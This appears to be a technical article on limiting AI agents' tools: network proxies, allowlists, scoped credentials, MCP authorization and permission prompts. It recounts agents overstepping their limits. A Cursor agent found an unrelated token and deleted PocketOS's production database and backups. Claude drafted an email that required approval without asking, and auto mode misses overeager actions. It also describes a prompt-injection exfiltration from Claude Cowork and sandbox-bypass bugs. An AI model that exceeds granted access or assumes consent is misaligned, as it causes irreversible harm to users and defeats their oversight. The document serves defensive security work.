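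A malicious server can ignore the proxy environment variable, but its direct connections will fail because the proxy is its only route out. *Permission Denied* (2026), a test of coding agents under strict security policies, uses a firewall rule to do the same. The rule rejects any traffic that bypasses the proxy, including traffic from programs the agent starts. Some legitimate programs fail too, because most database drivers and plain SSH also ignore the variable.

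A proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic has to rely on the host name that the tool supplies. The platform for testing coding agents described in *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) also checks that the name at the start of the encrypted connection matches the one the tool requested. But Anthropic warns that some services will deliver a request to a different site named in its encrypted contents. Only a proxy that decrypts the request can detect this.

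Decryption takes more work to set up, because the tool has to trust the proxy's certificate. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes adding such a certificate to the system's list of trusted certificates and to the separate lists that some programming languages use, then configuring common package managers. The proxy can also read every password and message that passes through it, so it is a sensitive part of the trusted computing base.

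| Method | What its rules can restrict | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall based on addresses | IP address and port | Addresses change, and sites share them |
| Proxy without decryption | Host name and port | It can't limit what the tool does at an allowed host |
| Proxy with decryption | Host, path, type of request and content | It takes more setup and can read every secret sent through it |

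A proxy can also help an engineer write the allowlist. The one in *Avalon-M1* has an audit mode that logs the requests a policy would refuse but lets them through. Once the policy is in force, the proxy refuses disallowed requests immediately and returns a reason, so tools don't hang waiting for a reply.

An engineer also has to check which programs the filter covers. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* found that only some agents had even basic network filtering. The firewall for GitHub's Copilot cloud agent applies to commands the agent runs, but not to MCP servers or setup steps. A user who turned it on could easily assume it covered the email server.

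Even the strictest policy needs testing. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a bug, since fixed, in which the sandbox didn't properly enforce policies with no allowed domains. A tool that should have had no network access could still make connections.

### How data left Cowork through an approved domain

A proxy that checks only host names can let data reach an attacker's account. In the upload of a user's files from Claude Cowork, described earlier, the request went to an approved domain, `api.anthropic.com`, but carried the attacker's access key. The proxy had checked the domain but not which account would receive the files. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, credits the discovery to Prompt Armor.

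Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy that decrypts traffic to Anthropic's service. The proxy passes only requests that carry the token issued to the session's virtual machine, and rejects any other key. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere, which is a less obvious way around the network limits.

The new proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. Code that takes full control of the virtual machine may therefore be able to tamper with the proxy, which would be harder if the proxy ran outside.

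Anthropic concluded that allowing a domain gives the tool access to every function reachable there. If *A* is the set of allowed domains and *F*(*d*) is everything a program can do at domain *d*, including with someone else's account, then the tool's network access is

$$N = \bigcup_{d \in A} F(d)$$

For Cowork, *F*(`api.anthropic.com`) included uploading files to any Anthropic account. The repair made *F* smaller without removing the domain from *A*.

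Some functions of language model services could let an agent get around limits on files and network access. *Who Grades the Agent?* mentions storage that one session could use to leave files for another, as well as web searches and code that run on the provider's computers, where their traffic never passes through the user's proxy. The paper's platform blocks all of these by default and forwards only requests for the model to generate a response.

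An allowlist can therefore permit far more than its length suggests. *Permission Denied* uses a 205-entry allowlist adapted from the default list for Claude Code on the web. As with the google.com rule described earlier, an engineer should check each entry to see whether a stranger could receive data there, as is possible at a code-hosting site.

A proxy can narrow *F*(*d*) with rules for particular paths. In GitHub's firewall, a rule for a domain also covers all its subdomains, while a rule for a web address covers only that path and anything below it. Anthropic's proxy for Git checks details beyond the path, such as the branch, before it attaches the real access token, which it keeps outside the sandbox. Such rules need maintenance because a service can change its paths or add new functions to a permitted path.

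### Package installers

A package installer has to download code published by strangers, and it often runs some of that code immediately. Its allowlist tends to be long. For example, GitHub's default list covers the package registries of 12 programming languages, as well as common sources of containers and operating system software.

Installing every package in advance allows the least access, because the tool then doesn't need the registry while it works, but somebody has to repeat the installation whenever it needs a new package. If an agent must install packages during a job, the proxy can send its requests to an internal copy of the registry, or to a snapshot from a chosen date, as *Beam Model Technical Report* describes. Like pinning, a snapshot keeps out later malware but delays urgent fixes, and the organisation has to maintain the copy.

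NVIDIA recommends allowing only registries that the organisation has checked, and blocking installations from arbitrary web addresses or Git repositories. A public registry may still serve content that the engineer doesn't expect. *Avalon-M1* reports that the public server for Go packages would provide later versions of the code an agent was working on, which could contain the solution to the agent's task.

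Limiting the types of request a program can send also helps. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a setting that permits only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which normally retrieve information without changing anything. This would let an installer download packages but should stop malware like TanStack's from publishing infected ones. A program can still leak stolen data by putting it in the address of a page it requests.

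### Browsers and search tools

Nobody can list in advance every site a research tool will need, but a tool that only has to search may not need direct access to those sites. By default, Codex searches an index of web pages that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. The commands the agent runs therefore need no network access for the search, but the results are somewhat less current and can still contain misleading instructions.

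A tool that has to open live pages can have wide network access if it holds little data worth stealing. An engineer can run the browser in its own sandbox with no user files, no saved passwords and no route to private networks, and delete the sandbox after each job. The browser can't upload the user's documents or use sites that require the user to log in. If the tool needs an account on one site, a second browser limited to that site is safer than adding the account to the first.

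*Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends that exceptional access require a person's approval and go through a proxy that inspects the traffic. This suits an agent that occasionally needs an unfamiliar site, but it would make ordinary browsing too slow. Restricting a browser to retrieving pages is less disruptive, though many forms and web applications would stop working.

If the model gets private text from another tool, none of these designs stops it from passing that text to the browser. Preventing that requires limits on how the agent combines its tools.

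### Tools that start other programs

Limits on files and network access have to apply to every program a tool starts, because the host application can check the original tool call but can't control what those programs do next. A build tool, for example, may start a compiler, a test program and several scripts that don't appear in the call. *Flowsh* (2026), a shell for AI agents, runs each command in a sandbox, and any programs the command starts inherit the same limits. Anthropic's and Codex's sandboxes do this too.

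Inherited limits don't cover work that a program sends to a service outside the sandbox. For example, the service that creates Docker's containers normally runs on the host, so a tool that uses Docker needs the microVM recommended earlier, despite its higher memory use.

Claude Code also lets users exempt chosen commands from the sandbox. An exempted command runs with the user's full access, and a file in the project may control what it does. For example, `docker compose` reads a project file that specifies which containers to start and which host folders to mount in them, so an agent that can edit the file can control what the command does. If a program needs only one more folder or network host, Anthropic advises allowing access to it in the sandbox instead of exempting the command.

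Some build tools do such varied work that no fixed list of allowed actions suits them well. Joos and Pradel's AgentBouncer uses fixed rules for routine system calls and has a language model judge the others before the kernel carries them out. In a test of 340 attacks on a coding agent, it reduced the attacks' success rate from 99.4% to 10.6%. It added an average of 47 seconds and about a third of a cent to a normal task, and caused only 0.25% of harmless tool calls to fail.

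That overhead is small for a long programming job. But about one attack in ten still succeeded, so AgentBouncer works better as an addition to fixed limits than as a replacement for them. If a fixed limit stops a build tool from reading the SSH keys, the tool won't leak them even when the model makes the wrong decision.

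## Giving a tool credentials without excess authority

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, along with the backups stored beside it. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, when a credential didn't work, the agent searched the code for another, found an access token in a file unrelated to its job, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. Railway later restored the data from its own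 off-site backups, according to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*.

Railway deleted PocketOS's volume because it received a valid token that allowed deletion. No attacker was involved. Limiting the agent to the project folder would not have prevented the deletion, because the token was in the code the agent was working on.

Newer models may be less likely to exceed their limits. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, was less likely to escape sandboxes in controlled tests (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

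### What a service can tell from a request

A service that receives a request checks whether the credential is valid and allows the action. It usually can't determine which program sent the request, or whether a user, a misled model or malware chose the action. Requests made with stolen tokens "appear legitimate to resource servers", according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026). This is also why Anthropic's servers couldn't detect the uploads to an attacker's account through an approved domain. Logs don't help much afterwards. Anthropic points out that when a poisoned tool result has led an agent to leak data, the log shows only a successful, authorized call.

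A service can enforce only the limits attached to a tool's credential. If three tools share a key, all three get the same access, and an engineer can't revoke the key for one tool without breaking the other two.

### How much authority database tools request

*MAP* measured excess privileges in tool servers that use SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The researchers started with 10,862 MCP servers from two public collections, found 272 that used SQL databases and obtained the code of 254. They compared the privileges requested in each server's setup material with the operations in its code, and classified both as read-only, write or admin, which covers changes to the database's structure and accounts.

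| Finding | Servers |
|---|---|
| Requested a higher class than the code used | 207 of 254 (81.5%) |
| Explicitly requested root, superuser or all privileges | 47 of 254 |
| Requested those powers but only selected and inserted data | 31 of the 47 |
| Contained hardcoded credentials | 46 of 254 (18.1%) |

The recommended account for one server was a superuser account, although the server only read three tables of metadata. Hardcoding credentials creates a separate problem because anyone who can download the code gets the password. Deleting the password from the latest version isn't enough, since it remains in the repository's history.

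The 81.5% figure describes what the setup material requests, and a careful administrator may have granted less. It may also be unfair to servers that run whatever query the model writes, because such queries don't appear in the code. On the other hand, three classes are too few to catch every excess. For example, a server that needs one table but requests read access to all of them counts as correct.

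The researchers also demonstrated what excess authority allows by giving a reporting server an administrative credential and using misleading text to steer the agent towards an administrative operation. The database deleted a table of users' names and email addresses and logged the deletion as a normal command from an authenticated account.

### How MAP limits a process

MAP's remedy is to leave the credential as it is and limit the process that uses it. An administrator gives each server a ceiling, which is the highest class of operation its job requires. The ceiling then works like this:

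1. MAP recognises the server's process by its program name, command line, user and parent process, and records its ceiling in the kernel.
2. When the process sends data, a check in the kernel determines whether the data is a database query. Other traffic passes.
3. The check reads the first keyword of the query. SELECT is read-only. INSERT, UPDATE and DELETE are write operations. CREATE, DROP, ALTER and TRUNCATE are admin operations, and so is any keyword the check doesn't recognise.
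4. If the class is above the ceiling, the send fails and the query never reaches the database.

The classes are in the order read-only ≺ write ≺ admin. If *C*(*m*) is the class of query *m* and *P*(*p*) is the ceiling of process *p*, the rule is

$$\mathrm{Allow}(p,m) \iff C(m) \preceq P(p)$$

A reporting server with a read-only ceiling can run SELECT but not DROP TABLE, even if it logs in as a superuser. When the researchers repeated their attack with this ceiling, the normal report still worked but the deletion failed.

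The researchers got 123 of the 254 servers running under MAP, and the legitimate operations they tried still worked. MAP added an average of 28 microseconds (4.4%) to each query. The 99th-percentile delay rose by 39.6%, and median throughput fell by 13.6%, from 1,418 to 1,225 queries per second. Someone waiting for an agent's answer wouldn't notice the added delay, but the lower throughput could matter on a busy database.

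### What MAP can't stop

A server with a read-only ceiling can still read the wrong table. A write ceiling permits DELETE, so a server that only needs to insert rows could also erase all of them.

Checking only the first keyword can let harmful commands through and block harmless ones. PostgreSQL can accept several commands in one message, so a message that starts with a harmless SELECT and continues with DROP TABLE would apparently pass as read-only. The researchers tested variations in capitalization and leading spaces, but don't report testing combined commands. MAP would also block many complex but harmless reads because they begin with WITH, which it would treat as an admin operation.

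MAP also lets through any message type it doesn't support. The prototype handles one type of query message for MySQL and one for PostgreSQL. Many programs send prepared statements, which use other types.

A compromised server may be able to avoid the check by starting another program, giving it the password and sending the query from there, because a new process doesn't automatically inherit its parent's ceiling. MAP therefore needs a sandbox that stops the server from running other programs. MAP also can't stop someone who steals the password from using it on another machine.

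The design assumes that the tool server and the database run on the same computer. Many companies use a hosted database instead, usually over an encrypted connection, and a check in the kernel can't read SQL that the tool server has already encrypted.

### A separate account for each tool

The researchers call a separate, minimal database account for each server "a strong baseline". For a reporting tool in PostgreSQL, it might take two lines:

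```
CREATE ROLE report_tool LOGIN PASSWORD '...';
GRANT SELECT ON orders, products TO report_tool;
```

This account can't read the customers table, although MAP's read-only ceiling would allow it. The database enforces the limit on every command, whichever process or machine sends it, so a tool can't get around it by combining commands or using a second process. The log also shows which tool sent each query.

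Creating the account is easy, but someone has to find out which tables the tool needs and keep the grants up to date. According to the research, servers often accept an existing connection string, so users can paste in whatever credential they already have. Some setup guides recommend a broad service key.

A separate account is the better choice for a new tool. MAP is more useful when several older servers share an account that is hard to split, or as a second check against accounts with excess grants. With both in place, a query has to satisfy MAP's ceiling and the database's own grants. MAP also has an audit mode that records what it would have blocked, which could help an engineer work out what each old server needs before splitting the account.

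### Excess permissions in the cloud

Cloud platforms let engineers write permissions much finer than three classes, but developers often don't use them. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) examined 789 open-source applications built for AWS Lambda, Amazon's service for running small functions on demand. The study's program, PrivLess, worked out which permissions each application's code needed and compared them with what the developer had granted.

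One study found that the median application had nine permissions and needed one, and that 47.7% of the applications had more than they needed. In 88.6% of them, a single policy covered every function, so a function that reads a list could get the same access as one that deletes records.

In one task-management application, five functions shared six permissions on a single database table, though each function needed only one of them. An attacker who took over the function that lists tasks could also delete them. Agent tools that share one cloud role create the same risk.

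Wildcard entries such as `s3:*` add to the excess because they permit every action on Amazon's file storage service, including any that Amazon adds later. Of the 789 applications, 184 had a wildcard in their list of actions, and 354 applied permissions to any resource in the account.

The sample comes from public code and was not limited to agent tools, so the exact shares may not carry over to them. The analysis can also miss permissions that a function needs. When the researchers ran some of the applications with reduced permissions in an AWS emulator, 29 of 31 functions behaved as before. They attribute one of the two failures to a missing permission, which PrivLess had removed because it missed a call in third-party code. As with a manifest, an engineer who removes permissions should run every function afterwards.

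They also tried actions whose permissions they had removed, and AWS refused every one, as intended. This test is useful for any new key, because a key that permits what its job requires may also permit much more.

### Four ways to supply a credential

Engineers can give a tool access to a service in four main ways, listed here from weakest to strongest:

| Method | What an attacker who takes over the tool can do | Main cost |
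|---|---|---|
| Long-lived key in the environment | Anything the account allows, from any machine, until someone revokes the key | Almost none |
| Scoped key | Only the permitted actions, but from any machine and until someone revokes the key | Someone has to find out which actions the tool needs |
| Short-lived scoped token | The permitted actions until the token expires | A trusted program has to issue new tokens |
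| Broker that holds the secret | Only what the broker accepts, while the attacker can reach it | Someone has to build and protect the broker |

*A long-lived key* is common partly because it is simple. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) still specifies that local servers take their credentials from the environment, where every package in the server's process can read them. Naming the exact variable in the manifest keeps other tools' keys out of the process, but it doesn't protect the tool's own key.

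A *scoped key* permits only certain actions or resources. It usually gives the largest improvement for the least work, because the service enforces the limit and the tool's code doesn't have to change. Each tool should have its own key, so that an engineer can revoke one tool's access without interrupting the others.

*A short-lived token* limits how long a thief can use a stolen copy. Someone who copies a one-hour token at a random moment can use it for half an hour on average. But malware that stays in the tool can take each new token as it arrives, and serious damage can happen before a token expires. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, and TanStack's attackers needed a short-lived token only long enough to publish their packages.

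The credential that obtains new tokens should stay outside the sandbox, or anyone who steals it can keep renewing their access. In Claude Cowork's local design, for example, the user's credentials stay in the host computer's password store. The virtual machine gets a token with reduced permissions for each session, and Anthropic can revoke that token without affecting the user's login.

A *broker* is a separate program that holds the secret and calls the service on the tool's behalf. It checks each request from the tool and passes back the service's reply. An attacker who takes over the tool can misuse its access while the connection lasts but can't copy the secret and use it elsewhere.

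How much a broker helps depends on what it checks. If it attaches the key to any request for the right host, the tool still has all the key's authority. A broker that accepts only "send a message" requests can limit the tool to that action even if the key allows more. The broker also becomes part of the trusted computing base, and one that holds keys for 20 tools is a better target than any of the tools. It should therefore be small, and each key it holds should still have a narrow scope to limit the damage if an attacker breaks into the broker.

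### Scopes under MCP's authorization rules

For remote servers, MCP bases its rules on OAuth, the standard behind web pages that ask a user to let one application access another. The user approves a list of scopes, and an authorization server issues a token that covers them. Under the Model Context Protocol revision of July 2026, a client gets its access in stages:

1. The client contacts the tool server without a token. The server refuses and should name the scope it requires, such as `files:read`.
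2. The client asks the authorization server for that scope, and the user approves it.
3. The client repeats the request with the new token.
4. If a later call needs more, the server refuses it and names the extra scope, such as `files:write`. The client then requests a new token with both.

This follows least privilege as long as the server names a narrow scope. If the server names none in step 1, the client should request every scope the server advertises, which produces the broad tokens described earlier. Model Context Protocol's security guidance justifies this fallback by arguing that a general-purpose client can't judge which scopes it needs, so the user and the authorization server should decide. But the guidance also lists advertising every possible scope as a common mistake. If a server does this, the user is asked to approve a long list of permissions before using any of them.

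Access also accumulates. At step 4 the client should ask for its earlier scopes together with the new ones, because otherwise it would lose access it still needs. If *S* is the set of scopes it has requested so far and *R* is the set the server now requires, the next request is for

$$S' = S \cup R$$

A client that needed `files:write` once in March may still have it in June. In an example from WorkOS, an agent tries to delete a production database using a token that received an administrative scope three hours earlier. The token is valid and the scope is sufficient, so the request goes ahead.

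Each token also has an *audience*, the server it is meant for. A server must reject tokens issued for a different server, and it must not forward the client's token to another service. For example, a remote mail server that calls a mail provider needs a separate token issued by that provider.

It's easy to narrow the client's token and overlook the provider's. The client's token limits what the client can ask the mail server to do, which helps if someone has misled the model. But an attacker who has taken over the mail server can ignore that limit and use the provider's token directly, so only a narrow scope on the provider's token limits the damage in that case.

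Many servers don't use any of this. Authorization is optional in MCP, and the protocol had no authorization framework until March 2025, according to *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026). In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested 414 MCP servers on the public internet in July 2026 and found that 91.8% had no OAuth. That probably overstates the share among all servers, since a server that requires a login is harder to test from outside. Some of the servers without OAuth may offer public information that needs no login. But Padilla also found 687 tools that could run shell commands and had no access controls, which such tools clearly need.

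### When a service's scopes are too coarse

An engineer can't limit a token more narrowly than the service allows. The Daily WTF's *empty pockets* explains that Railway's narrowest token can do anything within one environment. A team that wants a script to change its production system's web address settings has to give it a token that can also delete the production data.

The engineer can still reduce the risk by giving the tool a separate account or project, if it doesn't need the valuable data. For Railway, a broker could hold the token and accept only changes to the address settings, so the script couldn't delete a volume. Backups should be somewhere the token can't reach, since PocketOS lost its volume-level backups in the same call that deleted its database. If none of this is practical, it may be better for a person to make the occasional change by hand.

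### A send-only key for the email tool

The email server's manifest lets it read `MAIL_API_KEY`, but that entry doesn't limit what the key can do. Ana's tool doesn't need to read mail, but if she gives it a key with full access to her account, an attacker who takes over the server can read her inbox as well as send mail. The attacker may then get into her other accounts, since many websites let people reset a password through a link sent by email. Dhamsania quotes a Microsoft warning against granting "full mailbox access where read-only would do".

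If the provider offers a key that only allows sending, Ana should create one just for this server. Before giving the server the key, she can test it by sending herself a message and then trying to list her inbox. The provider should accept the first request and refuse the second.

The attacker could still send mail to anyone in Ana's name, using the key from any computer. A broker would help with both problems. It would hold the send-only key, set the sender's address and accept only messages to people on Ana's list of contacts. The server's permissions would then become:

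```
{
  "mcp.ac.network.client":  ["mail-broker.internal:443"],
  "mcp.ac.filesystem.read": ["/home/ana/outbox"]
}
```

The server no longer needs any environment variables, because the broker has the key and the sender's address. A compromised server now has neither the key nor a route to the provider, so every message must pass the broker's recipient check. The broker must accept connections only from this server's sandbox, or other programs on the network could send mail as Ana.

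Whether the broker is worth the effort depends on the account. For a personal address that sends a few messages a week, a send-only key is probably enough. A company whose customers act on its emails has more reason to run a broker, and could also limit how many messages the tool sends per hour. Even then, a compromised server could send a convincing false invoice to a customer on the list, because the tool must be allowed to email customers to do its job.

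## Getting permissions approved, renewed and withdrawn

The email server needs permission to use just one folder, one host and a key that can only send email. Somebody still has to approve these permissions, and reconsider them when the server changes or Ana stops using it.

### Who should decide

| Person | What they know | What they usually don't know | What they can sensibly approve |
|---|---|---|---|
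| Developer | Which access each function uses | What is on Ana's computer | The kinds of access in the manifest |
| Ana, the user | What the job is and which files it involves | What the code does | The folder and recipients for a job |
| Administrator | Which data is sensitive and which versions someone has reviewed | What Ana is doing today | Which servers people may install, and limits that users can't lift |

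Ana can tell whether a client should get a report, but if a decision takes technical expertise that users lack, Anthropic recommends that administrators set a limit that always applies.

MCP's specification calls for a human who can deny tool calls, but it splits responsibility for getting confirmation between the server and the host. The server can label a tool as destructive or send the user a question through the host, and the host decides whether to show a prompt. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 90% of destructive tools in the official registry have no confirmation step in the server. Of 41 popular open-source hosts and agent software kits, 32 have no approval step by default.

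The researchers paired destructive tools with 25 host applications and found no enforced human approval in 60.7% of the pairs. That share would fall to 5.4% if every host required human approval for any tool not labelled read-only or non-destructive. It would fall only to 56.7% if every host could relay the servers' questions to the user. An engineer should therefore turn on approval in the host. For an untrusted server, the host should also ignore the "read-only" label, because the server's developer wrote it.

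### When to ask

A person asked for permission at installation can refuse a tool before any of its code runs, but doesn't yet know what jobs the tool will do. At first use, the person has more context. Approval for each task can specify that task's files. Approval for each action is the most precise, but it produces the most prompts.

An administrator could approve the email server and its host at installation. Ana could approve the `outbox` folder when she first attaches a file, and the recipients at the start of each task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes standing permissions for routine, low-stakes tasks whose effects are easily reversed. Ana can't unsend a message, so she should get a separate prompt before one goes to a new recipient.

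### What a request should tell the person

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 81.3% were more likely to approve a request with a clearly limited scope, and 67.3% were less likely to approve one that didn't fit the task. The researchers recommend making clear whether the user can reverse an action.

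Here are two versions of the same request:

| Wording | Text |
|---|---|
| Poor | `mail-server` requests `mcp.ac.filesystem.read`. *Allow / Always allow* |
| Good | Attach `/home/ana/outbox/report.pdf` to a message to lee@client.example? You asked the agent to send Lee the report. The email tool will be able to read this file but not change it. You can't recall the message after it is sent. *Allow for this message / Refuse* |

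The poor version doesn't name a file, and its second button could permit every later read. The host should fill in the good version's details from the tool call and Ana's own request, not from the model's explanation or the server's description, because an attacker may have influenced either.

Refusals can be ambiguous too, because a user may be rejecting one action or ruling out the whole approach. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users specify which they mean. Otherwise, an agent that is refused permission to delete a folder with one command may try another.

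### How closely people read requests

Phones provided early evidence that people don't read permission requests closely. In 2011, Android listed an app's permissions just before installation. Felt, Ha and colleagues, in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 users and observed another 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions, and only 3% of the survey group correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. Still, a fifth of the laboratory group could describe a time when permissions had made them cancel an installation.

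Android later began asking users for permission when an app first needed access. Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues (2017) followed 157 people for six weeks and found that they accepted 84% of these requests (*Exploring decision making with android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys*).

Claude Code users approve even more requests. Anthropic first reported about 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless. Users do reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

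A better test is to include a request that people ought to refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most developers. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful.

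Surveys suggest that expertise doesn't solve the problem. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers about seven types of agent action, such as reading secrets or running destructive commands. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 67% of the other developers, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents, 70% did so, compared with 43% of those who didn't.

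In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% of respondents said they read requests carefully, and a third admitted they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds".

### Why fewer prompts don't prove more safety

In Anthropic's internal use, permission prompts fell by 84% after the company introduced its sandbox. This figure measures how often users were interrupted and doesn't measure harm. The sandbox can make prompts unnecessary by limiting what a command can reach, but a user can also get rid of prompts without adding any limit.

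According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Some users also write rules that allow any Python command, which is almost the same as allowing everything.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether setting rules in advance would help 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. One group approved every action individually. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

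The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group that used them blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% in the group that reviewed each action. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Yan compared whole designs, so the experiment doesn't establish why people with rules approved more excessive actions, though setting the rules may have made them feel safer than they were.

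To tell whether a change made an agent safer, an engineer should look at what the agent can do without asking and how many of its harmful requests people refuse.

### Letting a model approve actions

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced *auto mode*, in which a model makes most of Claude Code's permission decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original process:

1. Tools that only read or search run without a check, as do actions covered by a user's narrow rules. Auto mode ignores rules that could permit any code.
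2. The agent can edit files inside the project, where version control lets the user review the changes.
3. A model gives every other action a quick yes-or-no check, which tends to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the model reasons about it more carefully before deciding.
4. If the model blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

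The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output. The agent therefore can't persuade it to approve an action, and text on a malicious web page can't reach it directly. A separate check scans tool output for planted instructions.

Anthropic measured two kinds of error, missed dangers and needless blocks:

| Test | Quick check alone | Both checks |
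|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed, out of 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed, out of 1,000 synthetic cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An *overeager* action is one in which the agent tries to help but exceeds what the user authorised, as when the PocketOS agent used a token it had found. The second check makes auto mode practical because it would reduce the expected number of needless blocks in a job with 500 tool calls from about 42 to two. But it also lets dangerous actions through more often. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for overeager actions could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

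In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

Vague requests make this harder. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a test of an early version of auto mode on 128 scenarios that varied in how specific and how risky the request was. That version missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked. Some of those actions never reached the checking model, which missed 70% of the ones that did.

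In Anthropic's study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the obviously dangerous commands, including 800 that a tester approved. Testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026. The change is probably an improvement for users who approve everything. Anthropic accepts that it is arguably a step backwards for users who carefully read every request, and still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

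Anthropic describes auto mode as a layer "inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one". If an agent attempts 100 overeager actions and auto mode fails to block 17, the sandbox limits what those 17 can reach. But the sandbox won't stop the agent from deleting a permitted file when that's a bad idea, so the two work best together.

Users should also be able to tell when a model is deciding for them. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) set an email permission in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval". Claude created a draft without asking for approval and said it had inferred permission from their request.

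### Consent before anything runs

A permission prompt protects the user only if it appears before the code runs. A developer may download a stranger's project just to review it, but the project can include coding agent settings that contain hooks, which are commands that run automatically. Claude Code used to read a project's settings before asking whether the developer trusted the folder, so a malicious hook could run before the developer answered.

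In all three Claude Code flaws mentioned earlier, including this one, the program processed something from the project too soon. Anthropic fixed them by making the program wait for the user's agreement before reading or running a project's configuration.

As a general rule, nothing supplied by an untrusted project, including hooks, installation scripts and commands that start tool servers, may run before the user consents. The project's settings also shouldn't be able to change or answer the consent prompt. Anthropic advises developers to treat opening a project, loading its configuration and accepting local connections as cautiously as they would a request from the internet.

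### Which changes need a new approval

Suppose Ana has permanently approved `send_email`, and an update adds an optional field for blind copies. The tool's name is the same, but the agent can now copy every message to a stranger. *SchemaCaps* (2026) reports that the code editor VS Code ties approvals to a tool's name and keeps them after such a change. Claude Code's documented rules also match tools by name.

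A host could ask for approval again after every change to a tool's definition, but for the existing tools examined in *SchemaCaps*, this would have required 2,004 new approvals, 807 of them for changes to descriptions or titles alone. Under the paper's own method, the host ignores changes to descriptions and asks again only when a tool accepts a wider range of inputs. This produces fewer prompts, but a malicious server can avoid them by changing its behaviour while narrowing its inputs.

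*Same Name, Different Server* (2026) recommends asking for consent again when a server moves to a different host. It found that 4.2% of registered servers with several versions had moved, and the registry had no way to notify installed clients.

Some changes to a tool don't appear in its definition or version number. *ProbeID* (2026) describes repeated test calls to tools on 16 servers. From day 22 onwards, seven tools gave different answers from their original ones, although every server still reported the same version. Such differences can be harmless, since the data behind a service may have changed, but they are a good reason to test the tool again.

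The right response depends on who can judge the change:

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| New kind of access, or a wider folder or host list | Refuse the extra access until the user or administrator approves it |
| New input that lets the tool do more | Ask again and show the difference |
| New server address or publisher | Suspend the tool until an administrator has checked it |
| New description | Check it for instructions to the model before the model reads it |
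| New code with the same access | Have a reviewer check the code, without asking the user |
| Less access | Apply the narrower limit, but still review any new code |

### How grants accumulate and expire

Approvals that made sense individually can add up to much more access than anyone intended. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) measures this for several agents. Let *G*₀ be an agent's stored permissions at the start and *G*ₕ its permissions after *h* ordinary tasks. For a future action *a*, the measure is

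$$\mathrm{CHE}(h) = \Pr[M(G_h,a)=\text{allow} \mid M(G_0,a)\neq\text{allow}]$$

Conditional history exposure (CHE) is the share of actions for which an agent's permission check would have required approval at the start but no longer does. For Google's Gemini CLI, it was 12% after one task, 44% after two and 84% after 64. For the Goose agent, it reached 100% after one task. The tasks were harmless, but an attacker who later took over the agent could use all the permissions it had accumulated.

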